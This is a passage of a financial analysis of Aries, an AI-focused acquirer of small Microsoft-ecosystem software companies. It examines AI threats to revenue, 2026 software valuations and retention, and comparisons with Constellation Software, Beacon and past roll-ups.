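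Aries could also reduce staff without dismissing anyone. If 8 of a company's 80 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 4, its workforce shrinks by 5%. So even if Aries promised no layoffs, AI could still reduce the number of jobs.

The 2026 accounts of DQ Global and Add-On Products, likely to appear in 2027, should show whether their workforces grew or shrank in their first full year under Aries, because British and Danish companies normally report their average number of employees each year.

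## How AI could lower the value of the companies Aries buys

The AI tools that help Aries's engineers are also available to its customers, its competitors and Microsoft. Any of them could use those tools in ways that reduce an Aries company's revenue, though the products at risk differ for each.

### Four ways to lose revenue

Customers could build their own tools. DQ Global's software, which merges duplicate customer records, is exposed because the task is easy to describe and the result is easy to check. Business Central Insights is also exposed because AI models can now write many business reports on request. But a home-made tool needs upkeep. Suppose a customer pays $36,000 a year for a product, and an engineer with a salary of $200,000 could build a substitute in two weeks. Building it would cost about $8,000. If the tool then needs a day of work every week, upkeep costs $40,000 a year,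 more than the subscription. If AI cuts that to half a day a week, upkeep costs $20,000 a year, and the customer saves money from the first year.

New competitors could copy a product cheaply. Room booking software like that of Add-On Products once took years to write, but a small team can now produce a passable version much faster. A rival can reduce a company's revenue even if no customers switch, because they can cite its lower price when they renew. A 10% discount for everyone would cost the example company from earlier $1.8 million a year, half its EBITDA. Beacon's founder told The Next Web that cheaper code offers a "generational opportunity" to modernise old software, but start-ups can also use it to build replacements.

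AI agents could do work that employees do now, so customers would need fewer seats (licences for individual users). Workspace 365, which gives each employee a single screen for all their applications, is an obvious example. If a customer with 200 employees pays $15 a month for each, it spends $36,000 a year. If it then cuts 30 jobs, its renewal falls 15% to $30,600. Other Aries companies might gain from the same change. Agents need accounts too, which could give IS Decisions more logins to protect. AppXite says its customers are moving towards charging by use and selling AI services, both of which strain older billing systems.

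Microsoft could add the features that Add-On Products and DQ Global sell. It already offers desk and room booking through Places, and Dynamics 365 has long had basic duplicate detection. The two companies have survived because many customers want more than these provide. AI makes it easier for Microsoft to add what is missing, and a small company can't undercut a feature that customers get at no extra charge.

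| Threat | Aries products most exposed | Likely early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Customers build their own tools | DQ Global, Business Central Insights | Cancellations by customers with their own engineers |
| Competitors copy the product | Add-On Products, Work 365 | Discounts at renewal |
| Customers need fewer seats | Workspace 365 | Smaller renewals but few cancellations |
| Microsoft adds the feature | Dock 365, DQ Global, Add-On Products | Fewer new customers, then cancellations |

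Aries has reported none of these losses, but it also publishes no revenue figures in which they would appear.

### Software shares in 2026

Investors suddenly became worried about these threats early in the year. On 30 January the AI company Anthropic released 11 add-ons for its Claude agent, according to Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*. The add-ons let the agent handle legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks, some of them close to what Dock 365 and Business Central Insights sell. The following Tuesday, the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4%. By Wednesday it had fallen for six trading days in a row and lost about $830 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

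IGV, a popular fund of American software shares, peaked near $118 in September 2025, according to StockCharts' *The Claude Crash*. It dropped to $79.65 within a week of Anthropic's release. Software shares fell again in the spring, when Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model. Market Traders Daily's *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the S&P software index was by then down 25.5% for the year.

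IGV recovered almost as fast. It gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, closing at $111.31, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 13%, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026).

Valuation multiples moved the same way. The next table uses figures from the investment firm Meritech (2026), which estimates a listed company's ARR by multiplying its latest quarterly revenue by four. The April and October figures come from ScaleXP's *SaaS Valuation Multiples 2026* (2026), which quotes Meritech.

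| Date | Median price of listed software companies |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 8.7 times ARR |
| 9 April 2026 | 3.2 times ARR |
| 1 May 2026 | 3.7 times ARR |
| 14 August 2026 | 4.3 times ARR |
| 9 October 2026 | 4.4 times ARR |

At these multiples, a company with $18 million of ARR would have been worth about $58 million in April and $79 million in October, even if its business hadn't changed. Ehsan thinks the rally mostly reflects investors paying more for similar expected earnings, because software profits rarely rise that quickly. Similarly, share prices fell within weeks, but subscription revenue takes years to decline, so the fall is better evidence of investors' fears than of a change in customers' behavior.

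Buyers of private companies got much less of a bargain. The median purchase price in Software Equity Group's data barely changed between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Private owners can refuse a low offer and wait, so the companies that sold may have been better than average. But many owners still sold. Kroll found that software purchases in the first half of 2026 were on pace for about 2,670 in the year, the second-highest number on record, although very large deals were missing. So Aries may have paid close to earlier prices for companies that now carry an added risk from AI.

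### The autumn sell-off

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 had different causes. Investors mainly sold chip makers, partly because the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections raised fears of a political backlash against data centres. Software shares mostly kept their gains, Herbert (2026) reports in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic translation. By 26 November the S&P 500's software and chip indexes were both slightly down for the year, with software down less. A strategist at Deutsche Bank told Herbert that investors now viewed chips as they had viewed software six to nine months earlier.

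If competition makes AI very cheap, the companies that build it could earn poor returns while their customers use it to replace older software. So Dubach goes too far in arguing that investors can't sensibly expect spending on AI to fail and AI to destroy software companies at the same time. Still, trouble at chip makers does little direct harm to a business that sells billing software.

By November investors were also distinguishing between software companies. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72% and 89% since the start of the year. Salesforce and Adobe had each fallen by more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, by 58%. Investors had sold CrowdStrike and other shares when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, but later decided that more AI-driven attacks would increase demand for security products.

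IS Decisions works in the same broad field, so this change of mind is encouraging for Aries. But CrowdStrike is a large, fast-growing company, so its share price is a weak guide to demand for a French product that controls logins to Windows networks.

### Evidence from renewals

Renewals are better evidence than share prices because they record what customers paid. The survey firm Benchmarkit collected figures from 342 business software and AI companies for its 2026 report. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that median retention fell from 88% to 84%, and the level needed to reach the top quarter fell from 95% to 91%. These figures count smaller renewals as losses and leave out price rises and extra sales.

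Companies that charge per seat had the lowest median retention, which fits the worry about AI agents. Aleph, a finance software company, adds that these companies' revenue from existing customers shrank even after counting price rises and extra sales. Software for a single industry held up much better than general office software. Most of Aries's known products are general office software, since any large organisation might need to book rooms, manage contracts or clean up data. The main exceptions are the billing products for IT resellers.

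The SaaS CFO largely blames AI, because customers compare their subscriptions with AI tools and employ fewer people. That is plausible, but the survey measured retention, not the reasons for losing revenue. Bain's *New era in tech investing starts now* (2026) reports that net retention, which includes price rises and extra sales, has dropped about 8 points since 2021. Part of that decline probably came from customers cutting excess subscriptions they had bought during the pandemic. AI agents can hardly explain the earliest losses, because few companies used them then.

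Another benchmark is less worrying. In its 2026 benchmark, quoted by ScaleXP, the software lender SaaS Capital put median retention at 91% for companies with no outside investment and ARR of $3 million to $20 million. That group looks more like Aries's usual targets than Benchmarkit's sample does. The seven-point gap between the two medians is larger than the decline that caused the alarm, so the choice of companies matters a great deal. SaaS Capital (2026) also warns against comparing published retention figures, because companies calculate them differently.

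Most large software companies were also still beating expectations by the summer, according to Foley's *A note to clients on the Q2 numbers* (2026), which uses data from the investment bank Jefferies. The median company was growing at a low-teens percentage rate and turning 22% of revenue into free cash flow, but growth was slowing. This looks like gradual erosion rather than collapse, and an owner can miss it for some time if price rises make up for lost seats.

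The prices of software companies' bonds and loans fell alongside their shares in February, according to Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026). Many of these loans paid for private equity purchases, and PitchBook estimates that software made up about 18% of the value of US private equity deals in 2025. The lower loan prices reflect investors' fear of defaults and don't mean that borrowers have missed payments.

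Actual losses would come later. Suppose the example company, with EBITDA of $3.6 million, owes $2 million a year in interest, and its retention falls by four points. It loses an extra $720,000 of revenue in the first year and can still easily pay the interest. By the third year, its annual revenue is about $2 million lower than it would have been, and if it hasn't cut costs, its EBITDA no longer covers the interest. A low number of defaults in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that these companies are safe.

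### From 95% to 85% retention

A fall in retention from 95% to 85% would turn a company near the top of Benchmarkit's earlier survey into a roughly average one today. If a company makes no new sales, its revenue after *n* years is its starting revenue multiplied by its retention rate *n* times. For the example company, which starts with $18 million:

| | 95% retention | 85% retention |
|---|---|---|
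| After 1 year | $17.1 million | $15.3 million |
| After 3 years | $15.4 million | $11.1 million |
| After 5 years | $13.9 million | $8.0 million |
| Share left after 5 years | 77% | 44% |

If running costs stay at $14.4 million, the company still makes a small profit after four years at 95% retention, but at 85% it is losing money after two. It could save $4.5 million a year by stopping all sales and marketing, but at 85% retention that would only delay the losses until the fourth year.

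The company could replace the lost revenue by selling more, but that would be expensive. At 95% retention, it loses $900,000 of revenue in the first year and needs 25 new customers to replace it. At 85%, it loses $2.7 million and needs 75. At the earlier acquisition cost of $90,000 each, those 75 customers would cost $6.75 million, 50% more than its sales and marketing budget. Lower retention would also slow repayment to General Catalyst, or stop it before the fund had recovered its money.

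### Defences, and which of them AI weakens

Herbert reports that investors became calmer about software partly because established companies have large customer bases and data that competitors don't have. Ehsan adds that customers are likely to buy AI within the applications they already use, because those applications hold their records and permissions.

Tunguz reports in *A winner in every category* that Salesforce's AI agent product reached $1.2 billion of ARR and that existing customers bought more than half of it. This shows that an established company can sell AI to customers it already has. But Salesforce's shares fell by more than 30% in 2026, so investors apparently doubt that the new revenue will make up for what the company loses to AI.

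Aries's companies have several of these defences, but AI weakens some of them considerably.

| Defence | Example at Aries | How much AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is slow and risky | Moving prices and contracts out of Work 365 | A lot |
| The product connects to other systems | Add-On Products and Outlook | A lot |
| The product holds valuable data | Billing history at AppXite | Somewhat |
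| The product is a small part of the budget | DQ Global at a large hotel group | Somewhat |
| Customers must approve suppliers or satisfy regulators | IS Decisions at banks and hospitals | Little so far |

Switching costs are Aries's most important defence and probably the most fragile. Aries wants to use AI to set up Work 365's new customers, but a competitor could use the same kind of AI to read a reseller's old contracts and invoices and move it off Work 365. Suppose a rival charges $18,000 a year less but switching costs $50,000. The customer would need almost three years to recover the $50,000. If AI cut the switching cost to $15,000, the customer would recover it in ten months. Customers may still hesitate, because switching would still risk wrong invoices.

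Connections to other software used to keep out small competitors because each took time to build and maintain. AI can now write much of that code, which helps Aries connect its own products but also makes them easier for anyone to replace.

Data protects Aries less than it protects a company like Salesforce. Dock 365 and DQ Global work on contracts and records that stay in Microsoft's systems, so customers who prefer to buy AI from the company that holds their data will often buy it from Microsoft. AppXite and Work 365 are better protected because they hold resellers' billing history, which is hard to do without.

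A small bill also gives a software company some protection against being replaced. Suppose a customer could save $2,000 a year by replacing a $10,000 product. If comparing the alternatives takes 40 hours of staff time at $80 an hour, it costs $3,200, more than the first year's saving, so the customer may not bother. If AI does most of the comparison and staff spend only 10 hours on it, the cost falls to $800, less than the saving. The SaaS CFO reports that buyers are already examining every renewal more closely.

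Approval rules are more durable because they depend on people and institutions. A hospital has to know who is responsible if a login system fails, and its security staff have to examine any replacement. AI can help a new supplier fill in the forms, but it can't give the supplier a long record without a serious failure. This favours IS Decisions, although Microsoft has usually passed the same checks already.

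### Telling sound companies from weak ones

Fear of AI lowers the price of some software companies, and for some of them that fear is justified. Aries benefits from a low price only if the company is in better shape than the price suggests.

Suppose a buyer is choosing among companies with $18 million of ARR each. Half will keep their customers and are worth $90 million each, while the rest will lose many customers and are worth $36 million each. If nobody can tell which is which, a fair price is the average, $63 million. A buyer that pays this price for ten companies picked at random would expect to break even on the $630 million it spends.

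| Sound companies among the ten | What the ten are worth | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $738 million | Gain of $108 million |
| 5 | $630 million | None |
| 3 | $522 million | Loss of $108 million |

The choice is harder because an owner usually knows better than a buyer which customers are complaining and which have stopped using the product. Owners of sound companies may refuse $63 million while owners of weak ones accept at once, a problem economists call adverse selection. In the worst case, only weak companies are for sale, and the buyer loses $27 million on each.

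Slow growth can also lower a company's price. According to ScaleXP's account of Meritech's October figures, listed companies with similar combined scores for growth and cash flow traded at 10.9 times ARR if most of the score came from growth, but only 4.1 times if most came from cash flow. A profitable company that grows slowly is therefore cheap even if AI poses no special threat to it, and such companies are probably Aries's best opportunities.

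Before a deal, a careful buyer can compare what each customer paid at the last two or three renewals, which would reveal discounts and lost seats that a customer count doesn't show. It can also check whether people still use the product every week, and ask customers what they would do if Microsoft offered something similar. Aries has bought enough companies that work with Microsoft's software to judge the risk of competition from Microsoft better than most buyers. But renewal records from before 2025 mostly come from a time when customers had no good AI alternative, so even a long and excellent record may be misleading.

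The owner's reasons for selling also matter. A founder who is retiring, as at DQ Global, would probably sell whether or not AI threatened the product. A seller who keeps a large stake, as Atea did at AppXite, loses money along with Aries if customers leave. Aries can reduce its risk further by paying part of the price later, and only if customers renew. An owner who expects customers to stay has less reason to refuse those terms.

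## What other buyers of software companies have achieved

Constellation Software of Toronto has spent longer than almost any other buyer judging which software companies are sound. It rarely sells a company it has bought, so its record is the best test of Aries's promise to keep the companies it buys. But Constellation grew large without AI. The closest comparison for the AI half of Aries's plan is Beacon, which is as young as Aries.

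### Constellation Software

Mark Leonard, a former venture capitalist, founded Constellation in 1995 with about C$25 million from outside investors. It mostly buys companies whose software serves a single industry, such as public libraries or bus operators. It has bought over 1,000 companies, according to Morningstar's *Constellation Software Inc*, and the most common sellers are owners who ran the business themselves.

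Before buying a company, managers forecast its cash flow and calculate the yearly return at the asking price. They reject the deal if the return is below a set minimum, called the hurdle rate. If cash flow stays the same every year, the most they can pay is the yearly cash flow divided by the hurdle rate. The next table applies this to the flat company from the financing example, which has $20 million of ARR and produces $5 million of cash a year.

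| Minimum return | Highest price | Price as a multiple of ARR |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | $60 million | 3 |
| 12% | $42 million | 2.1 |
| 20% | $25 million | 1.25 |
| 25% | $20 million | 1 |

Outsiders usually estimate Constellation's minimum annual return on small purchases at 20% or more. A buyer can pay more for a company that is growing. With growth of 5% a year and a 20% minimum return, the highest price is $5 million ÷ (0.20 − 0.05), or about $33 million. That is 1.7 times ARR, still far below the 3.1 times revenue that small software companies sold for in early 2026. A buyer with this minimum has to look at many companies and reject most of them.

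Leonard wrote in a shareholder letter that when Constellation lowered its minimum return, expected returns fell on all its purchases, including those it would have made anyway. He still decided in 2021 to accept lower returns on a few very large purchases, because Constellation was producing more cash than it could spend on small ones. Aries would face the same problem if it started buying companies with $250 million of ARR.

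Constellation largely leaves the companies it buys alone, letting them keep their products and managers. This avoids the cost and risk of merging hundreds of businesses but gives up most of the savings Aries hopes to get from a shared platform. Constellation requires senior staff to spend part of their bonuses on its shares and hold them for several years.

Constellation uses cash from the companies it owns to buy more. In the third quarter of 2025 it had $529 million of free cash flow available to shareholders, according to Quartr's *Constellation Software (CSU) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). It paid $281 million in cash for acquisitions and agreed to pay another $134 million, most of it later. The quarterly dividend of $1 a share cost only about $21 million.

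The minimum return on purchases strongly affects how fast a group's cash grows. If a group reinvests a share *b* of its cash at a yearly return *r*, and its existing companies grow by *o* a year, its cash grows by roughly *o* + *b* × *r* a year. With 3% growth, 80% reinvested and a 20% return, yearly cash grows by 19% a year, from $100 million to $569 million after ten years. If the return is only 8.3%, yearly cash reaches $251 million.

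General Catalyst's claim on income would slow this process at Aries. If General Catalyst took 70% of the cash, as in the invented purchase, Aries could reinvest at most 30%, and its growth would fall to 9% a year even with a 20% return. In exchange, Aries can buy more companies at the start.

Constellation's revenue rose from about $210 million in 2006, when it listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange, to just over $10 billion in 2024. It issued almost no new shares in that time. Its shares began trading at C$17. In November 2025 they traded at C$3,385.76 (Stockhouse, 2025), a gain of about 31% a year before dividends.

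Even so, the November 2025 share price was about 36% below that May's peak of roughly C$5,300. Investors had begun to worry about AI, and Leonard had stepped down as president in September for health reasons. *Constellation Software Q2 2026*, by an investor who writes as burntheindex, discusses a further 5% drop around the August 2026 results.

Organic growth, which leaves out revenue gained through purchases, has been low and appears to be slowing.

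| Quarter | Revenue | Total growth | Organic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion | 16% | 5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | 17% | 3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $3.51 billion | 19% | 2% |

The last row comes from Morningstar's *Constellation Software Reports Higher 3Q Profit Boosted by Acquisitions* (2026), and acquisitions account for almost nine-tenths of the 19% growth. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Exchange rates raised the 2025 figure, which was 3% without them, and burntheindex estimates that growth in the second quarter of 2026 would have been 5% without an accounting effect at one subsidiary and some other anomalies. But most software companies raise their prices regularly, so little of the 2% organic growth probably came from new customers.

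Constellation therefore made its shareholders rich mainly by buying companies cheaply with its own cash. Aries's founders reportedly expect most of their gains to come from growth at the companies they buy, which has never been Constellation's strength.

### Beacon

Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery delivery company Instacart, started Beacon in January 2024 with Divya Gupta, a former partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Beacon buys software companies that serve campgrounds, youth sports leagues, mutual fund dealers and other customers that large investors tend to ignore. The companies usually have less than $20 million in annual recurring revenue. Beacon keeps their brands and teams and typically closes a purchase within 60 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beacon raises $225M to acquire and optimize software companies* (2026). To keep founders involved, it uses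 earn-outs, payments that a seller receives only if the company meets agreed targets.

General Catalyst helped lead Beacon's rounds of November 2025 and June 2026. Unlike Aries's December financing, both were sales of new shares.

| Announced | Amount | Reported value of Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $250 million | $1 billion |
| June 2026 | $225 million | $1.4 billion |
| November 2026 | Another $200 million | $1.75 billion |

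These figures come from BetaKit's *Beacon raises $250-million USD Series B* and *AI rollup company Beacon closes $225-million USD Series C round*, and from Nichols (2026), *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software*. If each valuation includes the new money, someone who owned 20% of Beacon before the first of these rounds now owns about 11%. The new shareholders can't demand payments from Beacon's income, as General Catalyst can from the companies Aries buys, but their share of any gains has no cap.

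Ganenthiran expected the November 2025 round to be Beacon's last, The Next Web reported. He said in June 2026 that he had raised more money because Beacon was buying companies faster than he expected, and those companies were growing faster than he expected after joining Beacon.

Beacon's faster buying shows mostly in its total number of companies, which rose from more than 30 in early June 2026 to 45 by mid-September. That fits its claim of roughly one purchase a week. The total was still 45 in early November, so either the pace dropped or the figure was out of date.

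Beacon's companies average about $4.4 million in revenue, based on the group total of more than $200 million that Nichols reports. Aries reportedly buys larger companies, with annual recurring revenue of $15 million to $20 million. Beacon can spread its engineers' work over many more businesses than Aries can, but each one has less money to gain from it.

Investors value Beacon at $1.75 billion, almost nine times its revenue. By October it had raised $560 million in total, so unless it also borrowed or used its companies' profits, it paid at most about 2.8 times their current revenue for all 45 of them. Some of the difference is cash Beacon hasn't spent yet. The rest is a bet that the companies will improve, and Beacon's investors have already recorded that gain on paper.

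### Beacon's 50% growth in earnings

Beacon's best-known result comes from its June 2026 announcement, in which it said its approach to modernising businesses had led to "more than +50% EBITDA growth over the last year". Beacon didn't say which companies this figure covers, and journalists read it differently. SiliconANGLE described it as growth in Beacon's own EBITDA, while Hemmadi, in *Beacon Software raises US$225M to keep buying and AI-ing small tech firms* (2026), described it as growth across the portfolio.

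If the figure includes new purchases, it is unimpressive, because a group that owns 15 companies earning $1 million each can double its EBITDA by buying 15 more like them, without improving any of them. Beacon was adding companies at about that rate or faster, so the figure more likely describes companies it already owned.

In that case it is based on very few companies. Beacon was buying a company every two weeks in mid-2025 and one a week by June 2026, so it bought at least 26 during the year and had only a little over 30 at the end. It may have owned between five and ten of them for the full 12 months, but its published totals are too vague for an exact count.

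Beacon also hasn't published how much of the growth came from AI. Hemmadi reports that Beacon credits AI "in part" and that it raises margins by moving accounting, human resources and other office work to a central team. Ganenthiran said in 2025 that Beacon was "not focused on cost-cutting", but sharing an accounting department is a way to cut costs.

At companies this small, ordinary changes could produce the whole increase. If Beacon's average company, with $4.4 million of revenue, starts with an EBITDA margin of 20%, its EBITDA is $880,000 and a 50% increase is $440,000. A 10% price rise would add that much if no customers left. Moving four jobs that cost $110,000 each to the central team would also add that much, if Beacon leaves the central team's costs out of its companies' EBITDA.

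There is better evidence that Beacon helps its companies build software faster. One of them, Let's Camp, makes booking software for campgrounds. The manager of a park in British Columbia asked for a way to email everyone staying there, and the tool was ready a few weeks later, according to *Beacon is building an AI empire by fixing Main Street's software* (Hemmadi, 2026). Let's Camp also used AI coding agents to build a product for marinas, The Logic reported.

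The email tool may help keep one customer, but the marina product could bring Let's Camp new customers, which would be the kind of growth Aries's founders describe. Beacon hasn't published the marina product's sales, so its success is unknown.

### General Catalyst's programme and its move to large companies

In 2024, General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion in its Creation fund, partly for AI roll-ups. It backs young companies that each build AI software for one field, then buy established businesses in that field and take on their customers. Many of the targets are service firms. Titan, for example, buys IT services firms.

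In theory, service firms have more to gain from AI than software companies do, because wages take up most of their revenue. A firm with revenue of $10 million, a wage bill of $6 million and EBITDA of $1 million would double its EBITDA if AI saved a sixth of the wages. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Titan could automate 38% of typical tasks at an IT services firm. Those tasks may take up only a small share of the time the firm pays for, so automating them might not save a sixth of the wages.

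General Catalyst joined the investment firm Trian and the Qatar Investment Authority in buying a much larger company, the asset manager Janus Henderson. The buyers agreed in December 2025 to pay $49 a share, or about $7.4 billion, and later raised the price to $52, or about $7.9 billion for the same number of shares. They completed the deal on 30 June 2026, according to Analist.nl's *Janus Henderson rondt take-private-transactie af met Trian, General Catalyst en QIA*.

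This deal is a poor guide to what will happen at Aries, because an asset manager earns fees on the money it manages. A rising stock market can therefore increase its income even if AI contributes nothing.

Long Lake's purchase of American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT) is closer to the roll-up strategy. Long Lake, founded in 2023 and backed by General Catalyst and others, acquires service businesses and installs its own AI platform, Nexus. It agreed in May 2026 to pay about $6.3 billion for Amex GBT, and the deal had closed by 1 October, according to TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*.

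Long Lake paid $9.50 a share for Amex GBT, 60% more than the previous closing price, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026), which implies that the shares had been trading at about $5.94. Unless the market had priced the company too low, Long Lake has to make it worth 60% more to shareholders before Long Lake's investors gain anything.

Debt makes an acquisition riskier. Miller (2026), in *Long Lake Management Acquires American Express Global Business Travel for $6.3 Billion*, puts the borrowing at about $2.5 billion, or 40% of the price. At 8% interest, that would cost $200 million a year, which Amex GBT would owe even if companies cut business travel.

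Amex GBT changed its chief executive within a week of the deal's completion. Drew Crawley succeeded Paul Abbott, who joined Long Lake as an operating partner, and the company called the transition planned, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026).

It is much too early to judge the results, and Amex GBT's earlier growth will make them hard to interpret. Its revenue rose 35% in the first quarter of 2026, before Long Lake owned it, but Business Travel News notes that this includes revenue from CWT, a rival it bought in September 2025. If Long Lake reports strong growth next year, it should say how much comes from companies Amex GBT bought.

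### Why many earlier roll-ups failed

Paul Carroll and Chunka Mui, who studied large business failures, wrote in *Seven Ways to Fail Big* (2008) that more than two-thirds of roll-ups had created no value for investors. The usual causes of failure have little to do with the industry, although most of those roll-ups were in older industries, and software companies are easier to run from a distance than shops or funeral homes.

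Many buyers grew only by acquiring other companies, and their share prices hid the problem for years. Suppose investors value a group at 15 times EBITDA and it buys small companies at 6 times. Each $10 million of EBITDA costs the group $60 million and adds $150 million to its market value. The rising share price then helps pay for the next purchase. If investors notice that the acquired companies aren't growing and cut the multiple to 6, the group gains nothing from new purchases and loses most of the market value that earlier ones added.

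Other groups overpaid, often with borrowed money. The Loewen Group bought more than 1,000 funeral homes in North America and filed for bankruptcy in 1999 with over $2 billion of debt. Competition with other large buyers had pushed up prices. Owning so many homes brought limited savings because funeral homes mostly serve their own towns.

Thrasio, a more recent case, bought small brands that sold on Amazon. It raised more than $3 billion and filed for bankruptcy in February 2024. Dozens of similar buyers had bid for the same brands when online shopping boomed during the pandemic. When sales later weakened, Thrasio still owed the money it had borrowed.

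Thrasio's history should worry Aries because Thrasio's brands depended on Amazon, which could change its fees and search results or sell a competing product. Most of Aries's known companies depend on Microsoft in much the same way. But subscribers to billing software are less likely to leave than people shopping for kitchen gadgets, and if General Catalyst can collect only from income, a bad year would not by itself cause Aries to default.

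Poor integration is harder to see from outside. A group that merges its companies' systems can lose customers and staff during the change, while one that keeps them separate pays for the same work many times. The Next Web warns that buyers like Beacon may build up "integration debt", meaning work they have put off and will eventually have to do. A group that buys one company a week has little time to integrate each one properly.

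The consulting firm McKinsey has repeatedly found that, among the world's largest companies, those that regularly make many small acquisitions tend to do better for shareholders than those that rely on a few big ones. Some of this may reflect better management, since well-run companies are probably good at most things, including acquisitions. The finding still counts in favour of Aries's earlier deals over a single purchase that costs more than the entire $500 million.

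### Judging Aries by these records

| | Constellation | Beacon | Aries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1995 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Companies owned | Over 1,000 | 45 | Eight known, more than ten reported |
| Usual product | Software for one industry | Software for one industry | Office software tied to Microsoft |
| Money for purchases | Its companies' own cash | Sales of shares | "Permanent capital", and now a share of future income |
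| Published results | Quarterly accounts with organic growth | Total revenue and one figure for EBITDA growth | No revenue or profit figures |

Constellation is good evidence that an owner can keep small software companies for decades and do very well. It is weaker evidence about how Aries will do. People study Constellation because it succeeded, and other buyers may have followed a similar plan, failed and been forgotten. Constellation also bought many of its companies when fewer buyers were competing for small software companies, and it didn't need to rebuild products with AI to earn its return.

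Beacon's methods are much closer to Aries's, but its record is shorter than the time many business customers take to replace a product. A price rise or a cut to support staff in 2026 shows up in that year's EBITDA, but the customers it annoys may not leave until 2028.

Nobody has published a comparison group for either company. If EBITDA rose by 50% at Beacon's companies and by 20% at similar independent companies, Beacon could take credit for at most 30 percentage points. Even that might be too generous, since a skilled buyer picks companies that were about to do well anyway. The fairest comparison would be with companies that Beacon tried to buy but lost to another bidder.

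The backers have reasons for confidence that don't depend on the 50% figure. One is the falling cost of code. Ganenthiran also expects small businesses to prefer to get AI from a supplier they already know and trust. This is plausible for a campground that has no engineers, but less so for the large organisations that buy from Aries, many of which have engineers and already buy a lot from Microsoft.

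Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst goes further, saying Beacon is "proving that thesis" by repeatedly modernising the companies it buys. He has presumably seen figures that outsiders haven't. But General Catalyst led both of Beacon's earlier rounds, and its stake gains value on paper whenever new investors pay a higher price, so it has a reason to praise the results.

The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which manages public pension money, is a more independent supporter. It invested $50 million in Beacon in November 2026, when more of Beacon's results were available to examine. But that is about 0.01% of the board's more than C$700 billion in assets, so it can easily afford to lose the money.

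Beacon could settle much of the argument with records it already has. It buys companies at different times, so it could compare those that have just received its AI tools with those still waiting for them, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support agents. Aries could run the same test, but with about ten companies, one unusually good or bad year at any of them could decide the result.
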